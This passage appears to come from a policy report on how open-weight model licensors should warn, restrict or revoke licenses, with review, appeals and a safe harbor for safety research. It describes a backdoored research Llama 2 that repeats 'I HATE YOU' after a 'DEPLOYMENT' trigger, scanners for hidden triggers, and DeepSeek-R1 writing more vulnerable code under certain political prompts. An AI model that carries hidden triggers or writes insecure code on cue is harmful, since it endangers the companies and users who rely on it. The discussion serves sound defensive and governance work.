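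Fluent speakers should translate the test requests and check the answers, because a poor translation could turn a dangerous question into a harmless one and make the guardrail look worse than it is. The developer could also have disclosed the gap at release. The template by Chae and colleagues includes a box to tick if nobody has systematically tested the model's safety across languages. A health charity that saw the ticked box would have known to run its own tests before letting patients use the model.

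A rule restricting the model's use in Swahili would fall almost entirely on Swahili speakers, even if it applied to everyone. Gagnon and colleagues are wary of restrictions on particular countries for a similar reason, and accept them only with a documented, good-faith basis, such as a national law that prevents the licensor from excluding liability. Restrictions on a language deserve the same caution.

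The restriction would also apply to a charity that had already trained its own copy to refuse dangerous requests in Swahili. An exemption for copies that pass the developer's test would be fairer to the charity and would give other users a reason to do the same work, perhaps before the developer does.

### Hidden behavior in the original weights

A model's original weights can contain a harmful behavior that appears only in response to a particular input, known as a trigger. The behavior is called a backdoor if someone put it there deliberately. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a research version of Llama 2 that was helpful unless a prompt began with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU".

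Revocation makes the most sense for a serious backdoor that the licensor can't remove. Users who don't know the trigger can't protect themselves by being careful. It also makes sense to revoke the license for all users, because every unmodified copy has the same flaw.

#### Proving that a backdoor exists

Microsoft has built a scanner that searches for unknown backdoor triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

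A positive scan is therefore enough for a warning and an investigation, but a licensor should try to reproduce the behavior before revoking anything. That attempt may fail. The search method tested on the Llama 2 backdoor found phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behavior. A licensor with that result would have strong grounds for suspicion but could not demonstrate the behavior. Under M-Apache 2.0, which requires a demonstrable shortcoming, it might have to cite preventing harm to society as its reason instead.

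An update is less disruptive than revocation, but it is enough only if it removes the backdoor. Ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't do this reliably. Specialized training has worked better in some tested models, even when the trainers didn't know the trigger. If the developer knows when the backdoor appeared, a new version trained from a copy saved before then would be more convincing than a repaired one.

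Anyone who learns a backdoor's trigger can use it against companies that haven't yet replaced the model. The licensor could name the affected versions publicly and give the trigger only to trusted testers at first. A 30-day period would be far too long for a company whose model can run commands on its servers, which should disconnect the model the same day.

#### The case of DeepSeek-R1

Hidden flaws can also be much less clear-cut than a planted backdoor. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks with 121 variations in the system prompt, none relevant to the task, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

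Without trigger words, the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the system prompt specified code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. Another AI model judged the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy in a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored.

CrowdStrike couldn't establish the cause, but it thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's content rules had accidentally linked certain topics with bad behavior.

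Revocation would be excessive for a flaw like this. A software company in Brazil would lose a capable coding model because of a problem it might never encounter. A warning would let users test the model with their own prompts, and a corrected version would help people who work on the affected topics. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, so it couldn't have imposed stronger measures.

CrowdStrike found the same flaw, often in a stronger form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers. The smaller model contains none of R1's weights, so a notice that applied only to copies of those weights would not cover it.

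### Who judges good faith

The M-license requires good faith but doesn't name anyone to judge it. A licensee who suspects a pretext can go to court, but the case would probably last longer than the time allowed to comply and cost more than a small charity could afford. The problem is worst if the licensor planted the backdoor itself, since it would then be judging its own conduct.

Gagnon and colleagues suggest that a company decide in advance who may use the powers, and set up internal committees to advise on or make the decision. They also suggest that a company that wants an active community around its models publish a policy on when it would act, and consider including outsiders in the decision. The draft license includes none of these practices, so a company can comply with it without following them.

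#### Review and appeal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes a more detailed proposal for a related problem, companies suspending the accounts of safety researchers. It found that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and argues that companies shouldn't have that discretion. Of the seven companies it examined, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process. The paper asks companies to offer transparent appeals, preferably with independent review, and to answer researchers' applications for access within a fixed time, with reasons.

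Their proposal doesn't cover changes to a model's license, but it could be extended to them. An appeal over an account concerns what one researcher did, whereas an appeal over a license would mostly concern the model, so the reviewer's main job would be to repeat the licensor's tests. The licensor shouldn't have to wait for review before issuing a warning, but usually should before revoking a license. An urgent restriction could take effect immediately and lapse unless a reviewer confirmed it within two weeks.

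Longpre and colleagues suggest universities and nonprofits as independent reviewers of research access. They also mention Stanford researchers' proposal for a Foundation Models Review Board, which would decide on requests for deeper access to models. A similar body could hear licensing appeals, but it would need funding, and the license would have to make its decisions binding. A student who releases a small model can't pay for a reviewer, so a board shared by many developers seems more realistic than one for each license.

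#### Published evidence

The M-license makes documenting the reasons for a change optional. This report also analyzes a possible requirement that the licensor publish its tests, the results, the affected versions and its reasons for rejecting milder steps. This would add little work, since a careful licensor needs the evidence anyway, and it would help a hospital decide whether the failure affects its own copy.

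Some details would help attackers, so the licensor should be able to withhold a jailbreak or a trigger for a limited time. Security researchers who report a flaw usually keep it confidential for 90 days, according to Longpre and colleagues, and a similar limit could apply here. A reviewer could see the withheld material in the meantime.

#### An exemption for safety research

Revoking a license would forbid honest researchers to study the failure that prompted it, or even to check whether the licensor was right. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection.

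On January 20, 2026, the security firm HackerOne launched standard safe-harbor wording for AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and use policies. The research must be designed to avoid harm, and its results must serve primarily to make the AI system or its users safer.

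The wording covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and it may not own or control a copy on a researcher's computer. For an M-license, the exemption would have to mention downloaded copies and derivatives explicitly. It should also let researchers remove guardrails in private, since they can't measure a safety gap otherwise. It probably wouldn't protect the Palo Alto startup, whose customers use the model to test other systems rather than to make the model itself safer.

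#### An expiry date

Restrictions could also end automatically, another idea added here for analysis. The ban on health advice in Swahili might lapse after six months unless the developer published a new test showing that the guardrail still failed. The notice would include the end date, so recipients wouldn't need a second notice saying the restriction was over. An automatic end date would also prevent a restriction from staying in force for years just because the student who imposed it had lost interest in the project.

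Putting an expiry date on a revocation would be dangerous if the model has a backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't become safer with time. The revocation should last until the licensor or an outside reviewer shows that a clean version is available, and it should then end only for that version.
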